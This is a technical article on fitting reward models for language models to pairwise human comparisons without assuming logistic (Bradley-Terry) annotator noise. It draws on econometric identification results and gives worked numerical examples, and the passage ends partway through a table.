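# Learning rewards from human comparisons without assuming logistic annotator noise

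## Pairwise comparisons, hidden rewards and annotator noise

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models fit reward models to pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (usually a person, sometimes another language model) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The true reward is hidden and annotators make mistakes, so fitting a reward model requires some assumption about those mistakes, or noise. The usual choice, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the noise follows a logistic curve. Since the 1970s, econometricians have studied what can be inferred from two-way choices when the shape of the noise is unknown, and much of their work applies to reward models.

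*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the user preferred that answer. A developer collects many such comparisons and adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), paid contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

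Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. One is selection, in which the language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Selection depends only on the reward ordering, meaning which of any two responses to a prompt has the higher true reward, so any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) base their case for alternatives to Bradley-Terry on this point in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

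The other use is training. Here the language model is a policy, a probability distribution π over responses, and the developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. With the standard penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, times a strength τ), the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

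If one response's reward exceeds another's by *d*, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(*d*/τ), so the sizes of the gaps now matter as well as their signs. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving τ, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that the scale of the rewards also stops mattering once the developer fixes how far the policy may move from the reference. Training therefore needs the reward function only up to scale, meaning up to one positive multiplier and a constant for each prompt.

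### The random utility model

Almost all work on learning from choices starts from the random utility model. Psychologists used such models for perceptual judgments, and economists for choices between modes of urban transport, before anyone applied them to language models, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The annotator perceives each response's true reward plus a random error, and picks whichever total is larger. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the true rewards and ε₁ and ε₂ for the errors. The annotator picks the first response when

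$$r_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + \varepsilon_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < r_1 - r_2 .$$

Let *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₂ be the reward difference, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference ε₂ − ε₁. If the noise is continuous, the first response wins with probability *F*(*d*). The function *F*, called the link function, converts a reward difference into a probability of winning. If the two errors are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, so two responses with equal rewards each win half the time.

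A particular noise distribution gives a particular link. Suppose each error follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−t)). Averaging over the value *t* of the first error gives

$$F(d) = \int e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\, e^{-t} e^{-e^{-t}}\, dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\, du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where the middle step substitutes *u* = e^(−t). This is the logistic curve, and with it the Bradley-Terry model.

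Normal errors give the older Thurstone model. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described an observer whose impression of the same handwriting specimen varies from one occasion to the next (*A Law of Comparative Judgment*). If impressions of different specimens vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between two impressions has standard deviation √2·σ. The better specimen then wins with probability Φ(*d*/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

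The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the better response wins. The normal noise in the last column has the same standard deviation as the logistic noise (about 1.81 for the difference), so that the columns don't differ merely because of their units.

| Reward difference | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, σ = 1 | Thurstone, spread matched to Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
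| 1 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 86.5 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 99.75 | 99.999 | 99.95 |

With matched spreads, the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves stay within about two percentage points of each other. The proportional difference is larger in the tails. At a reward difference of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,100 under Thurstone. Switching between the two models is still a weak check on the noise assumption, because real annotators may differ from both by much more than the models differ from each other.

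Thurstone defined the psychological scale so that impressions would be normally distributed on it, and suggested that experimenters try other shapes. According to Sun and colleagues, users of Bradley-Terry favoured the logistic curve for its empirical fit and mathematical convenience. Neither curve came from evidence about people grading chatbots. Accounts of the randomness also differ. Thurstone began with one observer whose judgments vary, while Sun and colleagues describe annotators who each judge deterministically but with a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The same formula covers both cases if the biases have the assumed distribution.

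### Three assumptions about the noise

The strongest assumption is that the link is known, meaning that the analyst specifies *F* before seeing any data. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both make this assumption. It would be justified if the noise came from many small, unrelated influences on a judgment, such as mood, reading speed or a half-remembered fact. The sum of such influences is approximately normal, so the Thurstone link would be about right if they were equally strong for every pair. Horowitz and Savin, in *Binary response models*, call it "restrictive and unrealistic" to assume that the analyst knows the functional form.

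Under the common-link assumption, the link function's shape is unknown and can be any increasing curve, but the same function holds for every pair, so the noise does not depend on which pair the annotator sees. Inattention can produce such a link. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people err at a constant rate even when the reward difference is extreme. This changes the link from *F*(*d*) to 0.9·*F*(*d*) + 0.05. At a reward difference of 6, the better clip then wins 94.8 percent of the time instead of 99.75, and its chance of winning never exceeds 95 percent at any reward difference. The paper gives no reason for choosing 10 percent, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes before estimating the share of random answers from data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, similarly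 flips the annotator's answer with a fixed probability; a 5 percent flip rate is mathematically the same as 10 percent random answers. An analyst who knew the rate could write the link down, but without it the link is still common to all pairs and its shape is unknown.

A common link may also favour one side. For example, some annotators pick whichever response they read first more than half the time when the two are equally good. Shuffling the order removes this bias, because the probability that a response wins, averaged over both orders, is [*F*(*d*) + 1 − *F*(−*d*)]/2, which still increases with *d* and equals one half at zero. With this averaging, the common-link assumption is a special case of the median assumption, the weakest of the three.

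Under the median assumption, the noise may differ in size and shape from pair to pair, as long as its median is zero. The better response then wins more than half the time, but how much more can depend on the pair. Ambiguity produces this type of noise, and Thurstone (1927) gives an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Specimens B and C are equally good, and both are better than A. Judges agree closely about A and B, but their judgments of C vary widely. Thurstone expected B to beat A in 90 or 95 percent of judgments, but C to beat A in only 70 or 80 percent.

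Normal noise whose spread depends on the response reproduces this pattern. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) lists it among its examples of random utility, with the ordinary Thurstone model as the case where all spreads are equal. The first response wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

Suppose B and C each have a reward 1 higher than A's, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for A and B but 1.2 for C. Then B beats A 92 percent of the time and C beats A 78 percent of the time. No single link function can map the same reward difference to both probabilities. Different reward differences can also produce the same probability. In another of Thurstone's examples, one gap in quality is 1.5 times as large as the other, yet the better specimen wins 71 percent of the time in both. Noise plausibly varies across language-model responses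 too, since a short factual answer is easy to grade, while a long technical one may be hard even for a careful reader.

The median assumption still rules out cases where most annotators choose the worse response because of a feature such as a confident tone. The median of the noise for that pair of responses is then no longer zero.

In econometrics, the median assumption is a conditional quantile restriction, and the common-link assumption falls under independence and index restrictions. Powell's handbook chapter, *Estimation of Semiparametric Models*, treats quantile restrictions separately from the other two.

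### The linear reward

In principle, an analyst could estimate a separate reward for every response. Public "arenas" that rank chatbots do something similar. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses come with about *N*/2 choices. The developer also needs scores for responses that no annotator has seen. The reward therefore has to be a function of measurable features.

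The simplest such function is linear. Let φ(*x*, *y*) be a list of numbers describing response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *w* be a list of weights. The reward is *w*·φ(*x*, *y*), each feature times its weight, summed. The reward difference is then the same weights applied to the feature differences:

$$d = w \cdot z, \qquad z = \phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2).$$

Suppose the features are factual accuracy, with weight 2, and length in hundreds of words, with weight −0.5. If one response is one point more accurate and two hundred words longer than another, its reward is higher by 2 − 1 = 1, and it wins 73.1 percent of the time under Bradley-Terry. Fitting the weights under that model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In a real reward model, the features are usually internal activations of the language model; Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B.

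Econometricians proved most of their results in this setting. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) models a person as choosing the first option when *w*·*z* + *u* ≥ 0, where the noise *u* has median zero for every value of *z*. In reward terms, *u* is ε₁ − ε₂. If the common-link assumption also holds, this is a single-index model, in which the choice probability depends on the pair only through one number, the reward difference, even when *z* has thousands of entries. Under the median assumption alone, the probability may also depend on other aspects of *z*, because the features can affect how noisy the judgment is.

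Large reward models usually learn the features along with the weights, so a theorem about a short, fixed list of weights does not automatically apply to them. Kallus keeps the single-index structure and replaces the linear function with a general class of functions that includes neural networks, but the guarantees then depend on how complex the class is.

### Identification, consistency, rates and efficiency

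A method can estimate the weights only if the data could determine them. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines a quantity as identified if the model and unlimited data of the given kind would together determine it uniquely. For pairwise comparisons, unlimited data would reveal the probability of each choice. These probabilities cannot identify a constant added to all rewards for one prompt, because it cancels out of every same-prompt comparison. They also cannot identify the scale of the rewards if the scale of the noise is unknown, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Logit and probit models (the econometric names for models with logistic and normal links) solve this by fixing the scale of the noise, as *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022) explains. With an unknown link, the analyst has to fix the scale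 of the weights instead, for example by giving the weight vector length 1.

An estimator, the procedure that turns data into an estimate, is consistent if its estimate comes arbitrarily close to the true value, with probability approaching one, as the number of comparisons grows. No estimator can be consistent for something that the data do not identify. Identification does not guarantee consistency, because a Bradley-Terry fit with the wrong link can converge to the wrong weights even when the data identify the right ones.

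The error of a correctly specified Bradley-Terry fit with a fixed number of weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* comparisons, which is called the root-*n* convergence rate. Under the median assumption, the maximum score estimator, which looks for the weights whose predicted winners agree with the most choices, has an error proportional to 1/∛*n*. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) credits this cube-root result to Kim and Pollard in 1990. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) attributes the slow rate to the estimator's objective not being smooth, since a small change in the weights either flips a predicted winner or has no effect.

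Suppose both estimators have a typical error of 0.10 at 1,000 comparisons. At 8,000 comparisons, the root-*n* error is about 0.035 (0.10/√8) and the cube-root error is 0.05 (0.10/∛8). The cube-root estimator would need about 22,600 comparisons to reach 0.035. The equal starting errors are only for illustration. The rate alone doesn't determine the error at a given sample size, so the estimator with the slower rate may still be more accurate on a small dataset.

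Efficiency compares the precision of estimators on the same data. When Bradley-Terry is correct, fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The efficiency loss of another method is its extra variance, or the extra data needed to make up for it. For an estimator that also converges at the root-*n* rate, this loss is a fixed percentage, so one with 25 percent more variance needs 25 percent more comparisons. For a cube-root estimator, the loss grows with the number of comparisons. In the example above, its variance is twice that of the Bradley-Terry fit at 8,000 comparisons and four times at 64,000.

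## What comparisons can reveal under each noise assumption

Policy training needs the reward up to scale, which is much harder to recover than the reward ordering that selection needs. Suppose three responses have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 10, 1 and 0. Selection picks the first response under both the true rewards and the model's scores. If the reference policy makes the three equally likely and τ = 1, training on the true rewards makes the best response 2.7 times as likely as the middle one, while training on the model's scores makes it about 8,100 times as likely. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because the gaps between successive responses are equal in the true rewards but have a ratio of 9 to 1 in the model's scores.

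Kallus proves under regularity conditions that, when the policy's permitted distance from the reference is fixed, the policy's error is at most a constant times the reward's error. The reward's error is measured after choosing one overall multiplier and an additive constant for each prompt to make it as small as possible.

The single multiplier matters because a language model has to serve many prompts. One candidate model may be better at medical questions and another at coding questions, and choosing between them requires knowing how much better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if the data show only which of two responses is better, no algorithm can always pick the most preferred model from a feasible set. The theorem assumes each verdict is fixed for a given pair. Real annotators are inconsistent, and how often they pick the worse response may also indicate how much worse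 it is. Whether an analyst can use that information depends on the noise assumption.

### One prompt under the median assumption

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt so many times that the analyst knows each win rate exactly. Under the median assumption, each majority favours the better response, so the win rates identify the complete ordering. The analyst needs only the pairs adjacent in the ordering, since A above B and B above C imply A above C. But nobody knows beforehand which pairs are adjacent, and if one of them is missing, the other comparisons can't determine its order.

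The win rates contain no information about magnitudes. To see this, take any other set of rewards *r*′ with the same ordering, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which response *i* beats response *j*. Give the noise for each pair a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma'_{ij} = \frac{r'_i - r'_j}{\Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})}.$$

This is positive because the numerator and denominator always have the same sign. (For a tie, both are zero and any standard deviation works.) The new rewards then reproduce every win rate exactly. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these rates with standard deviations of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.6. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit them equally well, with standard deviations of 189, 1.9 and 78. A 90 percent win rate may therefore come from a large reward gap, or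 from a small gap with little noise.

If we assumed only that the noise has mean zero, instead of median zero, comparisons would not identify even the ordering of the responses. Suppose the first response is worse by 1, and the noise is −2 with probability 0.9 and +18 with probability 0.1, so its mean is zero. The first response wins whenever the noise is below −1, so it wins 90 percent of the time despite being worse.

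Letting each response have its own normal spread is less permissive than the median assumption, but three responses then have three rewards and three spreads. Choosing an origin and a unit removes two unknowns, which leaves four for only three win rates. The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) is to collect a different kind of judgment: whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the response exceeds them with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

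$$\Phi^{-1}(q_1) = \frac{r-\tau_1}{s}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(q_2) = \frac{r-\tau_2}{s},$$

and these two equations determine the reward *r* and the spread *s*. With thresholds at 1 and 2, a response that passes the lower one 84.1 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time has reward 2 and spread 1. The calculation relies on the noise being normal, and two thresholds leave nothing over with which to check that.

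### Linear rewards

Reward-modelling datasets rarely contain every pair of responses to a prompt, so the analyst has to combine information across prompts. If the reward is linear in the features, knowing which response most annotators prefer in each pair can be enough to recover the reward up to scale.

The earlier reward has weight 2 on accuracy and −0.5 on length in hundreds of words, so one point of accuracy is worth 400 words. When one response is a point more accurate than the other, it wins most comparisons if it is less than 400 words longer and loses most if it is more than 400 words longer. The length difference at which the majority switches reveals the trade-off between accuracy and length. Finding that point doesn't require knowing the size of the majority, so the shape of the noise doesn't matter.

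The general result is in Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, restates its conditions for differences between two sets of features, which is the form that pairwise comparisons take:

- The features are not collinear, meaning that no weighted sum of the feature differences (other than the one with all weights zero) equals zero for every pair.
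- At least one feature with a nonzero weight is continuous with wide support. For almost all values of the other feature differences, the difference in this feature has positive density on the whole real line.

The proof looks for pairs on which two weight vectors predict different winners. Let *w* be the true weights and *b* a rival that is not a positive multiple of *w*. Write *z*ₖ for the difference in the continuous feature and *z*₋ for the differences in the others, and suppose both weight vectors put positive weight on *z*ₖ. The first response is better when *z*ₖ exceeds the true cutoff, while the rival predicts that it is better when *z*ₖ exceeds a different one:

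$$\text{true cutoff: } -\frac{w_-\cdot z_-}{w_k}, \qquad \text{rival cutoff: } -\frac{b_-\cdot z_-}{b_k}.$$

Without collinearity, the cutoffs differ for some values of *z*₋ that occur with positive probability. Because *z*ₖ can take any value, it sometimes falls between them. For those pairs, most annotators choose the opposite of what the rival predicts, which rules it out. A rival with zero weight or the wrong sign on the continuous feature is also ruled out, because its prediction is wrong when *z*ₖ has the right sign and is large enough.

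If the noise were logistic, the absence of collinearity would be enough to identify the weights. Without a known noise curve, Manski notes, it only bounds them. Suppose that no two responses in the example differ by more than 300 words. The more accurate response then wins the majority in every pair with a one-point accuracy gap. The analyst learns that a point of accuracy is worth more than 300 words, but it could be worth 400 or 4,000. In his discrete-response paper, Manski also proves that the weights are not identified when the features have bounded support and the reward difference stays away from zero, because a small enough change in the weights then cannot flip any predicted winner.

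In the example, length differences that cover the region around 400 words are enough, and a density over the whole real line isn't needed. The condition is harder to judge for a language-model reward whose features are thousands of internal activations. These activations are continuous, but if the others nearly determine one of them, it can vary only slightly while they stay constant.

A finite dataset has a similar limitation even when the population meets both conditions. Suppose the observed length differences nearest the switching point are 380 and 430 words. Even exact win probabilities for every observed pair would show only that an accuracy point is worth between 380 and 430 words. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* defines the set of all weights consistent with the exact win probabilities of the observed pairs. It proves that a test that rejects the true weights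 at most 5 percent of the time also rejects any other weights in the set at most 5 percent of the time. Under Manski's conditions, the set shrinks to the true weights as comparisons accumulate.

### Features with only a few values

Some reward models use discrete features, such as rubric items that a grader marks yes or no. If every feature is discrete, even unlimited data may narrow the weights only to a range. Econometricians call this partial identification, and they call the weights consistent with unlimited data the identified set. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, study how estimators behave in this case.

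An earlier version of their paper, *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2024), has an abstract example that translates easily into rewards. Suppose every comparison sets a response with citations against one without. In some pairs both responses are correct, and in the rest only the one with citations is. Fix the weight on correctness at 1 and let α be the weight on citations. The reward difference is α in the first group and α + 1 in the second, and the majorities reveal only the signs of these two numbers.

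| Weight on citations | Majority when both are correct | Majority when only the cited response is correct | What the majorities identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| α above 0 | With citations | With citations | α > 0 |
| α between −1 and 0 | Without citations | With citations | −1 < α < 0 |
| α below −1 | Without citations | Without citations | α < −1 |

The exact value is identifiable only at α = 0 or α = −1, where one group of comparisons splits evenly. More generally, each distinct combination of feature differences gives one inequality, or one equation if the split is even, and the identified set is the region that satisfies all of them. Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the individual weights. The analyst can also use these bounds to see how much they gain as one feature's values become more closely spaced.

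The common-link assumption does not solve the problem. *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023), a still earlier version of the Khan paper, notes that a single value also cannot be identified when the noise is independent of the features. In the citation example with α above zero, the comparisons reveal the link function's height at two points, but the positions of those points depend on α, which is unknown. For any positive α, some increasing link function has the two observed heights at the positions α implies.

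Even splits make the weights easier to identify but harder to estimate. If α is exactly 0, annotators are indifferent when both responses are correct, but in any sample one side will usually be slightly ahead by chance. The maximum score estimator then returns either all positive values of α or all values between −1 and 0, each about half the time, and more data does not help. Khan and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of models, with the estimate converging to a random draw from several regions around the identified set. They propose resampling the data and keeping the weights that appear in more than a chosen share of the estimates, where the share is above one half. Because the two regions share only their boundary, α = 0, this procedure recovers the true value.

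### Flexible rewards

Manski's result depends heavily on linearity. Majority choices show where the reward difference crosses zero, and for a linear reward function those crossing points determine the weights up to scale. With a flexible function, the difference can change everywhere else while the crossing points stay the same. For example, if *r* is the true reward, then *r*³ and *e*^*r* predict the same winner in every pair, and a neural network that can represent *r* can usually approximate both. It can even apply a different increasing transformation for each prompt.

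Kallus concludes that under the median assumption, comparisons generally cannot identify anything much more complex than a linear reward up to scale. Identification fails for any class of functions that allows local bumps, because a small bump can change the size of a reward difference without changing its sign. Kallus still sees practical value in fitting the signs. A policy trained this way is optimal for some reward that ranks each pair correctly, although it may differ considerably from the optimal policy for the true reward.

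### Three responses and a common link

The common-link assumption makes win rates comparable across pairs. Where the link function is strictly increasing, two pairs with the same win rate have the same reward difference, and a higher win rate means a larger difference. With suitable triples of responses, the analyst can turn this ranking of differences into a scale for measuring reward.

Suppose A beats B 69.1 percent of the time and B beats C at the same rate. The two reward gaps are then equal, so if each is called one step, the gap between A and C is two steps. If A beats C 84.1 percent of the time, every other pair with that win rate also has a gap of two steps. Two such gaps end to end make four steps, and a response midway between A and B is half a step from each. With enough variety among the responses, the analyst can measure any gap in steps and also recover the link function.

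Kallus proves this with an additivity argument. Suppose two different explanations fit the same win rates: rewards *r* with link *F*, and rewards *r̃* with link *F̃*. For every pair, *F*(*d*) = *F̃*(*d̃*), where *d* and *d̃* are the two versions of the reward difference. It follows that *d* = *m*(*d̃*) for some increasing function *m*. For three responses to the same prompt, the difference between the first and third is the sum of the two intermediate differences, and this holds in both explanations. Writing *u* and *v* for the intermediate differences under *r̃* gives

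$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting *v* = 0 gives *m*(0) = 0. Adding *v* to itself *N* times gives *m*(*Nv*) = *N*·*m*(*v*), and dividing a gap into *N* equal parts gives *m*(*v*/*N*) = *m*(*v*)/*N*. So *m* is proportional to its argument at every fraction of a given gap. Because *m* is increasing, it stays on that line between the fractions too, so *m*(*u*) = *au* for some positive *a*. The two reward functions therefore differ only by the multiplier *a* and a constant that depends on the prompt.

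If each prompt has only two possible responses, there are no sums to compare. Swapping the responses shows that *m*(−*u*) = −*m*(*u*), but many curved functions have this property.

The responses must also provide enough variety in gaps. For every gap *u* in the relevant range and every small gap *v*, some prompt must have three responses with those gaps, and the process that selects pairs must be able to produce all three comparisons. Annotators don't need to make all three for any particular prompt. If the developer samples two responses per prompt independently from the reference policy, any two responses the policy can produce for a prompt may be compared. The gaps can come from different prompts because the link and the multiplier are the same for all of them.

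*Sign-SZPO* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning from comparisons, estimates only the sign of each reward difference, on the grounds that recovering the true reward without knowing the link is "difficult, if not impossible". The additivity argument shows that recovery up to scale is possible in principle when responses are rich and the same link applies to every comparison, and Kallus builds several policy-learning methods on it. Estimating only signs is still more cautious when the link may vary. For example, if annotators are less reliable on coding prompts than on medical ones, a method that assumes a common link will treat the more evenly split coding votes as smaller reward differences and give coding too little weight.

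### Four responses and three comparisons

A small example shows how much the noise assumption can matter when some pairs are missing. Let the noise difference be standard normal, and let four responses to one prompt have true rewards A = 2.0, B = 1.9, C = 1.0 and D = 0. Annotators compare only three pairs, but without limit:

| Comparison | True reward difference | Win rate of the better response | Log-odds |
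|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| C against D | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| B against D | 1.9 | 0.971 | 3.52 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward difference is the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. The model places A above D by 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34 and B above D by 3.52, so it ranks B over A and predicts that A would win only 45 percent of their comparisons. The true figure is 54 percent. The error arises because the logistic curve approaches 1 more slowly than the normal curve. Raising the win rate from 0.841 to 0.971 requires multiplying the reward difference by 2.11 under the logistic curve but only by 1.9 under the normal one.

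More data of the same kind cannot correct or expose this mistake. The three comparisons form a chain (A–C–D–B) with no closed loop, so Bradley-Terry can match all three win rates exactly.

The weaker assumptions leave the order of A and B open, but they don't leave the same things open:

| Assumption | B or C? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal link (correct here) | B | A |
| Bradley-Terry | B | B (wrong) |
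| Common link, unknown shape | B | Undetermined |
| Median assumption | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Under the median assumption, the comparisons show that A is above C, C is above D, and B is above D, but B could be anywhere above D. With a common link, B must also be above C, because B beats D more often than C does. A is above C by the same distance as C is above D, but B's lead over D could be more or less than twice that distance, depending on the shape of the curve. The normal and logistic curves both fit the data but put A and B in opposite orders.

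Direct comparisons of A and B settle the question under either weaker assumption, because A wins 54 percent of them. With about 600 comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error is four percentage points, which equals the gap between 54 and 50 percent, so a conventional test would miss the difference about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 1,240 comparisons.

Under the common-link assumption, the developer could instead compare B with C. B would win 81.6 percent of the time, less often than A beats C, so the developer could rank A above B without comparing them directly. But if both win rates against C had to come from new data, the developer would need about 1,700 comparisons of each pair to match the precision of 600 direct comparisons.

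## When a Bradley-Terry fit still orders responses correctly

As comparisons accumulate, a Bradley-Terry fit converges to a fixed set of rewards even when the link is wrong. White (1983), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, shows that maximum likelihood estimates generally converge in this way, although the quantities of interest may converge to the wrong values. Selecting between responses only requires the limiting rewards to be in the right order, which they are under some conditions.

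The limit is the logistic model closest to the true win rates. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which response *i* beats response *j*, *n*ᵢⱼ the share of comparisons that involve those two, *s*ᵢ the fitted reward of response *i*, and Λ the logistic curve. With unlimited data, the fit maximizes

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\Big[\,p_{ij}\log \Lambda(s_i-s_j) + (1-p_{ij})\log \Lambda(s_j-s_i)\Big].$$

This is the same as minimizing a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair's true and fitted win rates, with weights *n*ᵢⱼ, so pairs that annotators see more often count for more.

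At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each *s*ᵢ is zero. The derivative of log Λ(*x*) is 1 − Λ(*x*), so each pair contributes *p*ᵢⱼ − Λ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), and there is one score equation per response:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\Big[\,p_{ij} - \Lambda(s_i-s_j)\Big] = 0 .$$

Each response's fitted number of wins must equal its actual number. The fit can still be wrong on individual pairs, as long as the errors for each response cancel out. If the comparisons form no closed loops, every error is zero. If they do form loops and the link function is wrong, some errors usually remain, and their size depends on the frequencies *n*ᵢⱼ.

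### Every pair compared equally often

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often. The frequencies then cancel out of the score equations. Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, gives

$$G(s_i) = \tfrac12 + \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } G(s) = \sum_j \Lambda(s - s_j).$$

Because *G* is strictly increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count.

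If all comparisons share the same increasing link, average win rates put responses in the right order, whatever the link's shape. When *r*ᵢ is greater than *r*ₖ, response *i* has a larger reward difference than response *k* against any given opponent. The link turns that larger difference into a higher win rate, so response *i* also has the higher average.

The argument works whenever all responses face the same mix of opponents, even if the frequencies are unequal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for pairs in which both responses are drawn independently from one policy π. For every response that π can produce, the fitted average win rate against π equals the true one. The function *G* becomes a weighted sum, with weights π(*j*), and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The result covers the common practice of sampling two responses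 per prompt from the same language model. It does not cover data that always pairs one model's responses with another's, or pairs that the developer has filtered.

Even when the fit orders responses correctly, the sizes of the reward differences can depend on how often the policy produces each response. Suppose three responses have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the noise difference is standard normal. If the policy produces all three equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit has two equal gaps of 1.73. If it produces the best response 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, the gap between the best and middle responses becomes 1.70, and the gap between the middle and worst becomes 1.91. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no Bradley-Terry model matches the true win rates exactly, some change in the sampling policy changes the fitted rewards.

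Repeated rounds of training can be a problem because each round changes the policy, and the old reward model is then no longer the best fit to the new responses. Under a shared link function, a refitted model would still rank the responses in the same order, but a policy trained with it could differ.

Average win rates can give the wrong order under the median assumption. Suppose responses X, Y and Z have rewards 1.2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 3 for X and 0.5 for the other two. X beats Y 53 percent of the time and Z 65 percent of the time, while Y beats Z 92 percent of the time. X has the highest reward and wins a majority against each of the others, but its average win rate is 59 percent, compared with 70 percent for Y. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks Y first because the larger noise in judgments of X lowers its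 average win rate.

The result also assumes that the reward model can score each response independently. A model with limited capacity shares parameters across responses, so its likelihood equations hold only for certain combinations of responses.

### Adding comparisons of A and B

The earlier example had normal noise and four responses with rewards A = 2.0, B = 1.9, C = 1.0 and D = 0. From comparisons of A with C, C with D, and B with D, the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly put B above A. Adding direct comparisons of A with B, which A wins 54 percent of the time, completes a cycle of comparisons. The fit then puts A above B only if there are enough of these direct comparisons.

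Let the three original pairs be equally frequent, and let *k* be the number of A–B comparisons for each comparison of any one of those pairs. The score equations for A, B and C are

$$\begin{aligned}
\big[0.841-\Lambda(s_A-s_C)\big] + k\,\big[0.540-\Lambda(s_A-s_B)\big] &= 0,\\
\big[0.971-\Lambda(s_B-s_D)\big] - k\,\big[0.540-\Lambda(s_A-s_B)\big] &= 0,\\
\big[0.841-\Lambda(s_C-s_D)\big] - \big[0.841-\Lambda(s_A-s_C)\big] &= 0.
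\end{aligned}$$

The equation for D follows from these three. Suppose the fit overstates A's win rate against C by *e*. Then the third equation implies that the fit also overstates C's win rate against D by *e*. The first two imply that it understates B's win rate against D by *e* and A's win rate against B by *e*/*k*.

The fitted rewards must also be consistent around the loop. The gap between A and B equals the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to D, minus the gap from B to D. Writing *L*(*p*) for the log-odds of *p*, this becomes

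$$L(0.540 - e/k) = 2\,L(0.841+e) - L(0.971-e).$$

The solution is *e* = 0.0067 when *k* = 1 and *e* = 0.0027 when *k* = 1/20. (These figures use unrounded win rates.)

| | A beats C | C beats D | B beats D | A beats B | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.540 | |
| Fit with no A–B comparisons | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.454 | −0.18 |
| Fit with *k* = 1/20 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.969 | 0.487 | −0.05 |
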